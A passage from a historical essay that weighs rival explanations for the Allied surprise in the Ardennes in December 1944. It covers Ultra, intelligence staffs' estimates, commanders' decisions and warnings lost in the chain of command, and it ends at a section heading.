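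The change also helps to distinguish this explanation from reliance on Ultra. On 21 November, Sibert's staff wrote that the Germans might be saving their armour for a major counter-offensive. Bletchley was already reading little of the German army's traffic in the west by then, so the lack of decrypts cannot explain why the staff worried less three weeks later.

Sibert told Pogue that nobody was reading his reports, so he asked Major Ralph Ingersoll, a well-known editorial writer, to make them livelier. In 1980 Pogue recalled that the resulting 12 December summary began with "The enemy has had it". He may have been paraphrasing, since the text that he and Cole print in their histories says that attrition was "steadily sapping" German strength. Ingersoll's involvement makes it hard to know how much of the summary's confidence was style. But Sibert seems to have believed its conclusion, because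 he defended it on 14 December when SHAEF's intelligence chief came to warn Bradley.

At 21 Army Group, Brigadier Williams's estimate was at least as confident, and the senior officers behaved as if they agreed with it. On 15 December, Montgomery's chief of staff left for England, and Montgomery asked Eisenhower whether he could go there himself the following week.

### The cautious field marshal

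Hitler had dismissed Rundstedt in July and recalled him in September. Allied officers admired Rundstedt, and the stubborn German defence that autumn raised their opinion of him. They expected him to save his reserves, counter-attack at a sensible moment and eventually fall back to the Rhine. In *A General's Life* Bradley wrote that he knew of nobody in authority who doubted that Rundstedt was in charge and would more or less follow the textbook. First Army's estimate of 10 December described Rundstedt as operating "without the benefit of intuition", apparently a joke about Hitler.

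Montgomery's headquarters assumed that Rundstedt would hold his armour back around Cologne and Bonn until the Allies had advanced well beyond the Roer, or until a sudden counter-offensive could ruin their prospects for the winter. The second condition was close to what Hitler wanted. According to Pogue, Williams reasoned that the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas if Hitler were still running the war, but that Rundstedt, a cautious man, was running it. Williams's next report began "How wrong I was". He had judged both men correctly but was mistaken about which of them was in command.

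The Allies had evidence that Hitler was in command, since he had ordered the August attack in Normandy and decrypts showed that he had taken personal control of Sixth Panzer Army. But the careful German defence since September looked like the work of a professional soldier, whom the staffs found easier to predict because he reasoned as they did. Pogue found "again and again" in the reports that American staffs assumed the Germans would not attack under such conditions because the Americans would not.

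### Why a weak Germany attacked

The staffs were right that Germany could not win by attacking. Rundstedt and Model thought so too. They considered the Ardennes suitable for an attack but doubted that their forces could cover more than half the distance to Antwerp.

Hitler had a different reason to attack. According to Barth, he knew that the British and Canadians were running out of men and hoped that a crippling blow would make them accept a separate peace. He thought the United States would not fight on alone, and that he could then send his western armies against the Soviet Union. Rundstedt believed the war was lost and wanted the best peace he could get. Pogue says Rundstedt would have accepted a smaller attack near Aachen to upset the Allied timetable and perhaps obtain better terms.

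The staffs judged the offensive's odds fairly well, but they predicted what Rundstedt would decide. The decision was Hitler's, and he saw approaching defeat as a reason to gamble. To use invented figures, if the offensive had a 5 per cent chance of splitting the Allies and defence had none, a leader who regarded all defeats as equally bad would attack, because 5 per cent is better than nothing. A general who cared about the terms of peace and the lives of his soldiers would probably refuse, because 95 times out of 100 the attack would use up the reserves and bring defeat sooner.

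The staffs' confidence also made a German attack seem almost welcome. In November Bradley told Smith that he would prefer a counter-attack, because the Germans would be easier to kill if they came out of their holes. When news of the offensive arrived on 16 December, Smith reminded him of his wish. "I'll be damned if I wanted one this big," Bradley replied. The offensive used up German reserves, and Pogue judged that it set back the Allied timetable by four to six weeks without becoming a catastrophe. But it cost the Americans heavily, so the certainty of eventual victory was no reason to discount the threat.

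### What the enemy can do and what he intends

Many officers concluded afterwards that the staffs had broken a basic rule of intelligence work. As Pogue stated it, intelligence officers must ask what the enemy is capable of doing at a particular time and place, without trying to guess what he may be thinking. An essay by Colonel Bernis on the website All World Wars contrasts the two approaches. An officer using the method of intentions considers every move open to the enemy, decides which one the enemy will make and plans for it. Under the method of capabilities, which Bernis prefers, the officer groups the possible moves into a few distinct cases, and his commander takes account of each one.

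At least on paper, American intelligence officers followed the method of capabilities. Barth explains that they listed what the enemy could do and left the commander to judge the enemy's intentions, while British officers estimated both capabilities and intentions. When the US Army's staff college taught the battle as an example in the early 1950s, it concluded that existing doctrine already stressed the proper evaluation of enemy capabilities. Deming takes this to mean that the procedures were sound and the officers had failed to follow them.

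The estimates suggest a subtler failure. In late October Bradley's staff named a counter-attack against any Allied breakthrough towards the Rhine as the enemy's most serious capability. But an armoured reserve strong enough for that could also attack before a breakthrough. By tying the attack to an Allied advance, the staff had put a guess about German intentions into a list of capabilities. Williams made a different mistake. He stated that Germany could not stage a major offensive, which was a wrong judgement of capability. Keeping intentions out of the list would not have protected him, since an officer who underestimates the enemy's strength will also leave moves off the list.

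A rule of warning wherever the enemy could attack would have produced too many warnings. If the German reserve could have reached any of five sectors, and the staffs had reviewed the danger every week for the ten weeks before 16 December, they would have issued fifty warnings, of which only the last one for the Ardennes would have been right. A list of what the enemy might do can settle little. First Army's list of 10 December gave four possibilities: a continued defence, a concentrated counter-attack at a time and place of the enemy's choosing, a retreat behind the Rhine, and collapse.

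Acting on every warning would also have drawn divisions away from Allied offensives. Cole puts VIII Corps's front at about 85 miles, which its three infantry divisions held at roughly a third of the strength that American doctrine required. Bradley would have needed about six more divisions to bring it up to strength, and SHAEF had only two in reserve. He would have had to take most of them from his own offensives, and commanders in other sectors could have claimed them on the same grounds. *The Winter Counteroffensives* similarly argues that commanders were used to gloomy forecasts and needed to hear which course was most likely.

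The rule is more useful when precautions take little effort. The U.S. Army's *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944* recounts that after Koch's briefing of 9 December, Patton kept his plans for an offensive towards Frankfurt and ordered only outline planning for an attack from the north. A staff can tolerate many false alarms if each takes only a few days of planning. Before moving whole divisions, a commander needs some idea of what the enemy intends, and in December 1944 that meant knowing that Hitler was in command.

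### Would more Ultra have changed the estimates?

More decrypts should have corrected the staffs if they were surprised because they relied on Ultra, but staffs convinced that Germany was too weak to attack might have explained the new evidence away, as they did with much of their other evidence. The way they interpreted the decrypts they did receive supports the second explanation. Barth reports that the requests for reconnaissance of the Meuse caused no great concern, and suggests that many officers took Ribbentrop's talk of an offensive as an attempt to reassure Japan. On 15 December an intelligence officer told the Allied air commanders that the Luftwaffe's continued move westward was only "defensive". According to Barth, some people, especially at Bletchley, even took the decline in Ultra traffic as a sign that victory might be near.

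Beevor gives another example in the chapter that Shaplin (2019) reposts on his blog. SHAEF received a report, based on talk among captured German officers, that mentioned 46 divisions. Beevor assumes that SHAEF dismissed it as an optimistic rumour because the number seemed impossibly high. The number was too high, since Hitler's staff had planned for at most 38, but the Germans were indeed gathering a very large force.

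A firm belief can survive a good deal of ambiguous evidence. In the earlier example, the clues multiplied an officer's odds by 16 and took him from 10 per cent to 64 per cent. An officer who started at 1 per cent, because he thought Germany too weak, would reach only about 14 per cent on the same evidence. Suppose instead that both officers read an order to attack towards Antwerp, and that such an order is 1,000 times likelier if an offensive is coming. Their earlier beliefs would then hardly matter, because that order alone would take the first officer to about 99 per cent and the second to about 91 per cent.

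Allied commanders had believed explicit German orders before, even for an attack with poor prospects. The decrypts about Hitler's August attack in Normandy were so valuable that Patton's headquarters began a special Ultra briefing every morning. If the Germans had sent their Ardennes orders by radio as freely as in Normandy, and Bletchley had read them in time, the staffs would probably have believed them, whatever they thought of Germany's strength.

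Bletchley would have gained much less by reading every message the Germans sent that autumn. It would have located more of the divisions in the Eifel, which might have worried a staff receptive to warnings. But the orders for the attack went by courier, and the movement orders carried the cover story. Barth notes that they began "in preparation for the anticipated enemy offensive". To a staff that read them, they would have seemed to confirm its own estimate.

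## The view that commanders and broken reporting were to blame

Eisenhower and Bradley, not the intelligence staffs, decided how many divisions held the Ardennes, and both later maintained that they had left the line thin as a calculated risk. If that is true, the surprise was partly a gamble that went wrong, and better intelligence might not have prevented it. Other accounts blame people further down the chain of command, who apparently noticed signs of the attack and did not pass them on.

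### Did the commanders choose the risk?

A commander who takes a calculated risk recognises a danger, judges how bad it could be and prepares for it. Eisenhower and Bradley certainly recognised the danger in the Ardennes. Marshall had raised it when he toured the front there on 11 October (the date in Van Doren's chronology), and the commanders had reassured him.

Marshall remembered another part of their answer in a recording he made in February 1957. In the Marshall Foundation's transcript, *Tape 13* (2014), he explains that they needed every man for their coming offensive towards the Roer, so they could either give it up or stretch a line that was already thin. Marshall thought this conversation took place about three weeks before the battle, but it was more than nine weeks before, so his memory for dates was poor after twelve years.

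On 8 November Eisenhower and Bradley visited Middleton's headquarters in Bastogne. According to Bradley's *A General's Life*, they agreed that four divisions could hold the sector. They reasoned that the Allies could move reinforcements quickly, the German units opposite were poor, no vital target lay within reach, and an attacker would struggle to bring supplies through the Ardennes in winter. Bradley published this account almost forty years later, but Eisenhower's letter to Marshall in January 1945 describes the same discussion and similar reasons, so the two men very probably did weigh the danger in advance.

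Part of their reasoning was right, since reinforcements did arrive in time to stop the Germans short of the Meuse. But they had assessed the German units in the Eifel before most of the assault force arrived, and they do not seem to have made a new assessment afterward. Other commanders noticed the change. On 24 November Patton wrote in his diary that First Army was making "a terrible mistake" by leaving VIII Corps static, because the Germans were probably building up east of it. On 5 December Middleton admitted to the visiting commander of Ninth Army that the Germans were now gathering in front of him instead of passing units through.

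The decisions of the last week give little sign that commanders were preparing for an attack:

| Date in December | Decision or report |
|---|---|
| 10 | Bradley asks Eisenhower for a newly arrived armoured division for the Ardennes, but Eisenhower sends it to the army group in the south |
| 13 | First Army takes part of VIII Corps's armoured reserve and gives it to V Corps for an attack farther north |
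| 14 | Eisenhower frees French troops from an operation on the Atlantic coast to fight around Colmar, in Alsace |
| 15 | The operations officer at SHAEF's morning briefing has nothing to report from the Ardennes |

Bradley's request is the best evidence that he took the danger seriously. One of his terrain experts had suggested that the Germans were hiding a build-up by moving two divisions through the Eifel for every one they left there. Yet three days later one of Bradley's own armies weakened the sector's reserve. SHAEF had been trying since 20 November to assemble a reserve corps, but Eisenhower wanted it mainly to reinforce a successful Allied attack. The staff got little further than asking the army groups which divisions they could spare.

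Middleton wrote in a letter of July 1945, cited in *The Winter Counteroffensives*, that his superiors had told him to simulate the arrival of new American units to draw German divisions to his front. He did some of this early in December and had orders to resume later. Ross, in *The Bulge*, the recollections of an American combat engineer, repeats a rumour that the deception included an invented infantry division. Ross thought it had made senior commanders welcome the German arrivals as a sign that the trick was working. He had no direct knowledge of what they thought, but Middleton's letter makes the idea plausible. Middleton's superiors would not have tried to draw more Germans to VIII Corps if they had feared a major attack there.

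Marshall doubted the whole defence. In letters to Van Doren in 1985, Pogue wrote that Marshall had asked for a pause in the 1957 recording, then said he thought the talk of stretching the line on purpose was hindsight and the generals had been surprised. When the tape resumed, Marshall mentioned that some people, including, he believed, Bradley, had thought it desirable for the Germans to attack there. According to Pogue, Marshall considered this hindsight too, and did not think the commanders had been "all that interested in German actions" that autumn.

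This evidence is weaker because Pogue may not have been in the room when Marshall spoke, and he wrote his letters 28 years later. The heading of the Marshall Foundation's *Interview with General George C. Marshall* (2014), another transcript of the same recording, describes Marshall answering questions that Pogue had prepared, while a sergeant ran the recorder. However, in his 1980 talk, Pogue had already quoted a similar remark by Marshall, who doubted that the commanders "had in mind wanting what happened".

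Marshall's scepticism is compatible with the visit to Bastogne. In November Eisenhower and Bradley accepted the risk of an attack they expected to be weak and easy to contain. After the battle, it was tempting to describe that decision as if they had accepted the risk of an attack by three armies.

### "Let them come"

The argument over what Bradley knew centres on a visit from Strong, SHAEF's intelligence chief, who described it to Pogue in a letter of August 1951. Strong wrote that for at least two weeks before the attack he had told SHAEF's morning conferences that Germany could send its new panzer army to Russia, use it against an Allied breakthrough, or launch a relieving attack with it through the Ardennes. The last possibility so impressed Bedell Smith that he sent Strong to warn Bradley in person. They talked for about 45 minutes. Bradley said he was aware of the danger and had earmarked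 divisions to move into the Ardennes if the Germans attacked.

Smith gave Pogue his own version that November. He recalled that Strong had expected an attack whenever the Germans could forecast six days of bad weather, but had not known whether it would come in the Ardennes or east of the Vosges mountains. Smith also recalled that Bradley replied, "let them come".

Bradley's first memoir, published the same year, contradicts both men. "No one came to me with a warning," he wrote, about the danger of a counter-attack there. But Eisenhower told a military historian that Strong had certainly made him aware of a possible breakthrough. He said he had discussed it in detail with Bradley and decided to keep attacking instead of building up a defensive line. All four men had reputations to protect. Strong wanted credit for a warning, and Eisenhower's version made the thin line look like a decision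 rather than an oversight. Still, three of the four remembered Strong raising the danger, so Bradley's denial is hard to accept as it stands.

Smith is the only source for Bradley's famous reply, but it sounds like Bradley, who by his own account had told Smith in November that he would welcome a counter-attack. Van Doren treats the reply as a dismissal of Strong's warning. If Bradley also mentioned his earmarked divisions, however, he may have meant that he was ready.

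The date of the meeting is uncertain too. Strong placed it in about the first week of December. Van Doren dates it to 14 December and says Sibert used it to defend his confident summary of the 12th, which he could not have done a week earlier. Bradley had at least nine days to act if Strong's date is right, but only two if Van Doren's is.

Pogue concluded that nearly all the intelligence chiefs had thought an attack in the Ardennes possible, and that the real dispute was over how clearly they told their commanders. Bradley wrote that only "an unequivocal indication of impending attack" there could have made him abandon his winter offensive. Strong had only a list of possibilities, and Bradley could have listened to him for 45 minutes and honestly not remembered it as a warning.

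There was a similar dispute at First Army. Dickson told Pogue in 1952 that Hodges had read his 10 December estimate and asked Bradley for two more divisions, and that Bradley had refused. But Hodges had told Pogue two years earlier that "all of us thought" the Germans would strike when the Americans crossed the Roer. Bradley's request to Eisenhower on the same day as the estimate gives Dickson's story some support, since Bradley might have refused Hodges because he had no divisions to give.

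Van Doren also recounts a late-night discussion on 14 December in which Dickson exclaimed, "It is the Ardennes!" The next day Dickson went on leave to Paris. He said he had given every warning he could and badly needed a rest, but Hodges thought Dickson would have stayed if he had really expected an attack.

### The quarrel with Montgomery

Van Doren thinks Bradley misjudged the Germans because he was absorbed in a contest with Montgomery. Bradley wanted the Allies to advance into Germany by two routes, with his own armies on one of them. Montgomery wanted a single main thrust in the north and a change in command of the ground forces. Bradley's November offensive was supposed to reach the Rhine, and its failure gave Montgomery a new opportunity.

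On 17 November, the day after the main attack began, Montgomery wrote to General Alan Brooke, the head of the British Army, that Eisenhower did not know how to direct such large operations. Later that month he and Brooke drew up a new command structure, and Montgomery pressed Eisenhower to admit that the Allies had suffered a strategic reverse. At Maastricht on 7 December, Eisenhower gave Montgomery the main effort and an American army to reinforce him, and reduced Bradley's operations to a supporting role. Bradley later wrote that "perhaps my professional future was at stake" at that meeting.

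Van Doren takes much of the correspondence between Montgomery and Brooke from David Irving, whom a British court found in 2000 to have distorted historical evidence in his work on Hitler. But Bradley's memoirs make clear that the quarrel was bitter, and its timing fits, since Bradley's staff began to play down the German threat the week after the Maastricht meeting.

The quarrel may have led Bradley to demand stronger evidence of an attack before he moved troops, without affecting how he read the intelligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving divisions to the Ardennes would weaken his offensive by 10 units, and that having them there would prevent a loss of 40 if the Germans attacked. Moving them makes sense once the chance of an attack passes 10 divided by 40, or 25 per cent. If a weaker offensive would also strengthen Montgomery's case, Bradley might count the harm as 20, and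 would then wait until the chance passed 50 per cent.

Van Doren cites no letter or diary entry connecting the quarrel between Bradley and Montgomery with a decision about VIII Corps. The quarrel also does not explain why Hodges expected the attack on the Roer, or why Eisenhower, who was trying to settle the dispute, also left the line thin. The History Reader's *December 16, 1944* traces the dispersal of American troops to Eisenhower's broad-front strategy, under which his armies advanced along the whole line. That strategy would have left him short of men for the Ardennes even without the quarrel.

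### Reports that stopped on the way up

Some soldiers in the Ardennes noticed the preparations. Captain Joe Soya commanded a rifle company in the 28th Division, in the middle of VIII Corps's front. On 13 December he told his new battalion commander that German patrols kept probing his position and vanishing when his men tried to engage them, and that he heard tanks and other heavy equipment moving all night. He asked the colonel to report this to the intelligence staffs, but the colonel asked whether he was getting nervous and told him that it was a quiet area. Another company relieved Soya's the next day. Soya told Van Doren this in 1982, when he already knew he had been right, and the colonel's side of the conversation does not survive.

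A second case comes from the 114th Signal Radio Intelligence Company, which monitored German radio opposite V Corps, north of VIII Corps. Jay von Werlhof, a traffic analyst, wrote in a veterans' magazine in 2003 that his platoon had located eight German divisions near the border south of Monschau and three more to the north. The platoon mapped them on 11 December. But the lieutenant in charge compared the map with the records of higher headquarters, which showed only four divisions on a longer stretch of front and placed some of the others the platoon had found in the east, in rest areas, or among units already destroyed. He refused to send the map, to avoid embarrassing the company.

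ibiblio, an online archive, lists von Werlhof among the company's men, so he was in a position to know. His account is still surprising, because the German assault units were supposed to be keeping radio silence, and it is not obvious how the platoon could have taken bearings on so many of them. The silence may have been leakier than the Germans intended, or von Werlhof's memory may have improved the map over 59 years. By his own account the company did send daily reports of growing activity to First Army and SHAEF, and the lieutenant held back only the combined picture.

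Van Doren also tried to measure how much information failed to reach higher headquarters. In six books on the battle, he counted 24 reports from the front, dated 13 to 15 December, that described signs of an attack. Four reached First Army, and one of those reached Bradley's headquarters. The sample is selective, since historians cite the reports that turned out to matter. Headquarters also received reports that were mistaken or suggested nothing unusual, and the count does not show how many of those they held back.

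A chain of command can lose most reports even if nobody in it is careless. A report from a company passes through a battalion, a regiment, a division and a corps before it reaches an army. If the company and each of the four headquarters above it pass on 70 per cent of what they have, only 17 per cent reaches the army, almost exactly the proportion Van Doren found.

Soya's colonel and von Werlhof's lieutenant had a more specific reason for stopping a report, which was that it did not fit what higher headquarters already believed. Higher headquarters believed that the sector was quiet partly because so few reports contradicted them, and that belief in turn influenced which reports officers lower in the chain of command passed up.

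Rivalry among the intelligence chiefs may have made this worse. Bradley had passed over Dickson, his former intelligence chief, when he chose Sibert for 12th Army Group, and Pogue found Dickson and Sibert competitive. Some officers discounted Dickson's warnings because he had a habit of placing German units in the west when they were known to be elsewhere. According to Van Doren, Smith demanded on 11 December that Sibert get Dickson "straightened out". But Pogue warned against making too much of these quarrels, because junior officers at the different headquarters often worked closely together.

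### What Bletchley kept to itself

Neil Webster regretted a similar failure over the silent armoured network. He worked in Bletchley's Fusion Centre, where analysts combined decrypts with traffic analysis before the results went to Hut 3. He remembered wanting to report the unit's suspicion to Hut 3, but his colleagues feared "a big fuss" and thought "we would look silly if we were wrong".

Hut 3's rule was to leave broad conclusions to the commands. Bennett explained, in a passage that siginthistorian quotes, that its officers could therefore hardly even suggest that several unrelated messages might mean something when read together. He allowed an exception when the reason came from Hut 3's own technical knowledge, and an unusual radio network would surely have qualified. If Webster's memory is right, the traffic analysts kept quiet because they feared embarrassment, and the rule need not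 have stopped them.

The rule against forecasts from Hut 3 had a sound purpose. Hut 3 saw mainly one kind of evidence, while the commands could compare decrypts with prisoners' statements, patrol reports and photographs. A forecast from Hut 3 would also have carried Ultra's prestige, and a staff might have counted it as new evidence even though it came from decrypts they had already read. The disadvantage was that nobody at Bletchley had the job of looking for a pattern across the signals, and the armies received only a selection of them.

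It is unclear how far the suspicion was passed on. Calvocoressi's book presents the new network as an example of valuable radio intelligence, as if Webster had told him about it in time. If he had, the information reached Hut 3 and went no further. Webster insisted that he told Calvocoressi only afterwards. Comer blames Bletchley's wider habits, including secrecy rules that kept analysts from understanding the work of the people who supplied their material, and snobbery that ranked codebreakers above everyone else.

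### Would another report have changed a decision?

Some reports did get through but changed little. On 14 December First Army repeated VIII Corps's account of a German woman who had seen troops and equipment massing near Bitburg, including engineers with bridging equipment. First Army's staff thought this might point to an offensive. The next day they noted that many prisoners were talking of an attack between 17 and 25 December, but concluded that it might be a "limited scale offensive" to give German civilians a Christmas victory. When VIII Corps suggested that new troops had arrived on its front, they commented that a fresh division was probably relieving an old one.

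Soya's report would probably have met the same response, and the withheld map might have too, although eight divisions would have been harder to explain as a routine relief. Ross remembered that when his unit reported German activity, higher headquarters dismissed it as a feint to draw troops away from the American offensive.

Commanders already knew that an attack in the Ardennes was possible, but they lacked a reason to think it was imminent. The reports of 13 to 15 December could have supplied one. They could hardly have made Bradley call off his offensive, given the proof he demanded, but they might have affected smaller decisions.

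The 4th Infantry Division, at the southern end of VIII Corps's front, showed that a commander could prepare without extra divisions or knowledge of the date of the attack. On 13 December its intelligence officer told Major General Raymond Barton about a large build-up around Bitburg, and Barton sent him to consult Sibert's staff in nearby Luxembourg City. What the officer learned there persuaded Barton to recall men from the rest areas behind his regiments, and on 15 December Barton met his regimental commanders to plan counter-attacks. If the same information had led First Army to return VIII Corps's armoured reserve, or the other divisions on the front to recall their men, the Germans would still have attacked a thin line, but its defenders would have been more alert.

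## What the evidence shows about the rival explanations

The four explanations of the surprise overlap, but their supporters would give different answers to these questions:

- Did the staffs conclude that no attack was coming because Ultra had given no warning of one?
- Could a careful reader of the decrypts have told preparations for an offensive from preparations for a counter-attack?
- Would staffs who thought Germany was nearly finished have changed their minds on better evidence?
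- Would a better forecast have led any commander to move his troops?

Bradley's headquarters and the First and Third Armies all received Ultra about the same enemy, but their intelligence chiefs used it differently and made different forecasts.

### How three headquarters handled Ultra

Ultra officers described these practices in reports they wrote in May 1945, and Howe prints excerpts. At 12th Army Group, Murnane and Orr worked in a room next to Sibert's office, where they sorted the signals into folders by subject. They briefed Bradley and his generals each morning, then held a less formal briefing at 11.30 for the heads of the intelligence branches and other cleared officers. They had split the briefing because a large audience discouraged Bradley and his staff from talking freely. Every day the order-of-battle chief went through the signals with Murnane and Orr and compared the signals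 with prisoners' statements and reports of troop movements.

This arrangement brought all the sources together, but its security rules made slow patterns harder to see. Murnane and Orr indexed order-of-battle details and any message they thought they might need again, and they burned each signal after 48 hours. If an officer considered the first German request for photographs of the Meuse crossings routine, he might not have indexed it. Two days later he could have recovered it only by asking Hut 3.

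Their section also sent the armies a weekly Ultra summary with the army group's current opinion of the enemy. First Army and Third Army therefore knew the views of Sibert's staff when writing their own estimates, and in December both disagreed with those views.

At First Army, Dickson had been showing Hodges the raw signals, but in early December he began to accept written summaries from the Ultra officer, Rosengarten, who explained twice a day whether the situation had changed and why. Dickson still read the summaries to Hodges himself, so Hodges never heard about Ultra directly from Rosengarten, who knew it best.

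An invented example shows the advantage of Koch's practice at Third Army, where the order-of-battle officer worked without seeing Ultra. Suppose the officer identified nine divisions, Ultra identified six, and three were on both lists. He found half of Ultra's divisions, which suggests that he found about half of all the divisions there. The true total would then be about eighteen, of which six were on neither list. If he had seen the decrypts first and looked for the divisions they named, his nine might have included five of Ultra's six. The same calculation would then give about eleven divisions, and almost none would seem to be missing.

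There is no sign that Koch did this calculation, and it would have given too low a total because night marches and radio silence hid some divisions from both sources. But even without it, a disagreement between the two lists would have shown him that one was incomplete. At 12th Army Group, the order-of-battle chief resolved such disagreements in Ultra's favour before anyone else saw them.

The evidence for Koch's method in December is weaker than it looks. Van Doren takes it from a report by Captain George Church, who joined Third Army on 18 March 1945. Melvin Helfers had been the Ultra officer there since June 1944. Anything Church knew about the autumn must have come from colleagues or files, and he may have described a routine that Koch adopted only after the Ardennes.

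### The warnings of 7 to 10 December

Howe counts about 20 German divisions, with about 500 medium tanks, assembled east of the Ardennes by 16 December. Three intelligence chiefs warned between 7 and 10 December that the Germans might strike.

| | Strong (SHAEF), 7 December | Koch (Third Army), 9 December | Dickson (First Army), 10 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | VIII Corps's front in the Ardennes, as one possibility | VIII Corps's front, north of the Moselle | Between Roermond and Schleiden, mostly too far north |
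| Date | None | None | After the Americans crossed the Roer |
| Scale | Strong enough to break the Allied line | Nine divisions opposite VIII Corps | An all-out attack to destroy the First and Ninth Armies |

Strong's estimate is known mainly at second hand, because Van Doren takes it from a 1994 history of the battle. Howe adds that SHAEF warned on 13 December of a German attack to relieve pressure elsewhere on the front unless the German concentration opposite First Army soon dispersed. The warning was more useful than a list of possibilities, because officers could check whether the concentration was still there. It was, and the attack came three days later. But First Army's front ran from the Aachen area to Luxembourg, so the warning did not single out the Ardennes.

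Koch's evidence was the most detailed. Zabecki (2024), in *The Untold Story of Patton at Bastogne*, lists the main facts Koch gave Patton on 9 December. Of fifteen armoured divisions in the west, only five had been in contact with the Allies in mid-November. Air reconnaissance had counted 226 trains north of Third Army's sector on 18 November alone. By 7 December the Germans had at least thirteen divisions in reserve, and nine divisions were opposite VIII Corps, more than faced the whole of Third Army.

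Koch counted four of those nine divisions in the line and five behind it. On the same day, VIII Corps's intelligence officer estimated that only four divisions faced the corps and that the Germans wanted the sector to stay quiet. The two officers may have agreed about the front line and differed only about the reserves.

Koch still underestimated the attack. According to the U.S. Army article on his briefing, he told Patton that the enemy would have a two-to-one advantage over the five American divisions immediately available in the area. His count was less than half the force that Howe gives for 16 December. His staff then called the danger a "spoiling offensive", much smaller than an advance to Antwerp. Zabecki quotes Third Army's report of 11 December that the Germans were capable of such an attack, while Van Doren quotes a summary of 10 December that they "probably intend" one. The difference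 matters because a staff can list a capability without expecting the enemy to use it.

Third Army shared the general mistake about Sixth Panzer Army. Zabecki says that Koch's analysts found two German assembly areas, one between Düsseldorf and Cologne and the other around Gerolstein in the Eifel, which troops entered only at night. These correspond to the two groups in Jodl's cover story. According to Van Doren, Third Army wrote in its daily summary on 13 December that the Germans would hold Sixth Panzer Army back for counter-attacks when the Allies next tried to cross the Roer. Koch had noticed the southern group that the Germans wanted to hide, but his staff still believed the cover story about the northern one.

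Dickson came closest to predicting the scale of the attack. The Germans did hope to destroy the First and Ninth Armies, along with the British and Canadian forces farther north. Rosengarten said after the war that Dickson's estimate was meant to warn that Sixth Panzer Army had stayed out of three weeks of fighting and was free to launch a counter-offensive. But Van Doren notes that the estimate used "counter-attack" and "counter-offensive" interchangeably. Dickson's forecast tied the blow to an American crossing of the Roer, so it is hard to tell whether he also thought the Germans might choose their own moment.

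He later claimed to have expected the attack by 17 December at the latest. Prompted by Hodges, Pogue asked him where he had been when it came. He said he had been in Paris, and First Army had needed some hours to find him. His written estimate does not give that date either.

A reader who combined Koch's location for the attack, Dickson's estimate of its scale and the signal SHAEF said to watch for would have had a good forecast. But he would also have had to reject Dickson's location and Koch's estimate of scale, with no obvious way of knowing that those were wrong.

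### Did the handling of Ultra make the difference?

Sibert's staff blended Ultra with their other sources and forecast no attack, and the contrast with Koch gives some support to Bradley's complaint about over-reliance. Montgomery's headquarters, where Williams wrote that Germany could not stage a major offensive, also fits the pattern. According to the NSA study of the Ultra representatives, regular intelligence staffs at British headquarters processed Ultra, with no special officer in charge of it.

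SHAEF may be an exception. Its intelligence chief, Strong, was British, and he did warn about the Ardennes. But the NSA study leaves SHAEF out, so it doesn't describe how his staff combined Ultra with other evidence.

Murnane and Orr mention no change in how Sibert's headquarters handled Ultra between its warning of 21 November and its confident summary of 12 December, so something else must explain why its estimates changed. First Army also fits poorly with the theory that trust in Ultra led to the surprise, because Dickson distrusted outside sources and still expected the attack too far north.

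With only three headquarters, chance could also produce the pattern. If exactly one of them was bound to identify the right sector, and its handling of Ultra made no difference, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was Third Army, which kept its sources apart.

Third Army also had reason to look north, since a German force there threatened Patton's flank. Koch asked for extra night photography of railway yards and road junctions deep in Germany, and his photo interpreters tracked several hundred trains a day. First Army was preparing to attack across the Roer, so its staff had reason to study the German forces there. Each G-2 saw most clearly the threat to his own commander's next operation, which could explain why Koch and Dickson differed even if both had used Ultra in the same way.

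The accounts also come from men with reputations to protect. Van Doren's notes cite Koch's memoir for the briefing, and the U.S. Army article quotes the same book. Koch died in 1970, four years before Winterbotham made Ultra widely known, so he could not have named it as a source. According to the article, a prisoner told Koch about a secret order for English-speaking troops to train in sabotage, but Bletchley had decrypted Hitler's order for a similar force on 26 October. The prisoner may well have existed, but a reader cannot tell from Koch's account how much Ultra contributed to his forecast.

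Patton's diary and Third Army's quick turn north give Koch some independent support. Part of the army's 4th Armored Division was on the road by midnight on 18 December.

Other intelligence chiefs were no more impartial. Pogue interviewed several of them between 1946 and 1948 and concluded that they had cooperated very little. Sibert and Dickson each claimed afterwards that he had been right and the other wrong. Pogue also reports that Williams meant to describe Strong as the "Chinless Horror".

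A rival explanation, that forecasts depended on estimates of German strength, fits these headquarters better. Strong, Koch and Dickson all thought the Germans had a dangerous reserve and warned of an attack, while Sibert and Williams thought the Germans were too weak and did not warn of one. However, this is partly circular, because a staff that considers the enemy too weak to attack will not forecast an attack. The explanation would explain more if historians knew why the staffs' estimates differed.

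The two staffs largely agreed on the number of German tanks. On 21 November Sibert's staff credited Sixth Panzer Army with perhaps 500, and two days later Third Army gave the same figure for the uncommitted German armour. Both estimates were close to Howe's figure for the force in the Eifel on 16 December. In November, at least, both staffs had a good idea of Germany's armoured strength and were uncertain mainly about its purpose.

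### The attack of 31 December

On 31 December the Germans attacked in Alsace, where the Allied line had thinned after Patton took his divisions north. Pogue says in a single sentence that the Allies had some Ultra this time and were better prepared, but he does not describe the decrypts or name a commander who acted on them.

It's tempting to treat the two attacks as an experiment in which the Allies were surprised without Ultra and ready with it. But all four explanations would lead a historian to expect better preparation on the second occasion:

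- Staffs that depended on Ultra now had some.
- Staffs that had misread decrypts in November now knew what preparations for an offensive looked like.
- Nobody could still believe that Germany was unable to attack.
- Commanders who had just lost ground in the Ardennes were more willing to act on a warning.

The German air raid of 1 January 1945 is a little more informative. Howe reports that Ultra had warned of a heavy German attack on the airfields of the Ninth Tactical Air Command, which supported First Army. Other sources gave similar signs. The command's general kept to his policy of attacking German airfields, but he also ordered flights into the air at dawn and sent fighter pilots to help anti-aircraft crews recognise German aircraft. When the raid came, two of his airfields already had planes in the air, and American casualties there were small. Elsewhere in Belgium the Germans destroyed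 many Allied aircraft on the ground.

This warning identified a target, and the general could take precautions without giving up his own operations. In December, by contrast, no decrypt identified VIII Corps as a target. Two weeks of general alertness were not enough to protect every airfield from the raid. Howe does not say whether the commanders who lost their aircraft had received the same warning, so it is unclear whether the difference lay in the intelligence or in what they did with it.

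The NSA study describes at least one occasion when Ultra corrected a belief in German weakness. Early in 1945, after the Allies had driven the Germans from the triangle of land near the Saar, other sources led people to believe that two German armies had practically ceased to exist. Decrypts showed otherwise, and prepared the commander of 6th Army Group for the Germans to form a new line quickly. But the example comes from Ultra officers, who had an interest in showing that their work mattered, and by then commanders had learned from the Ardennes to be careful.

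### Evidence that would settle the four questions

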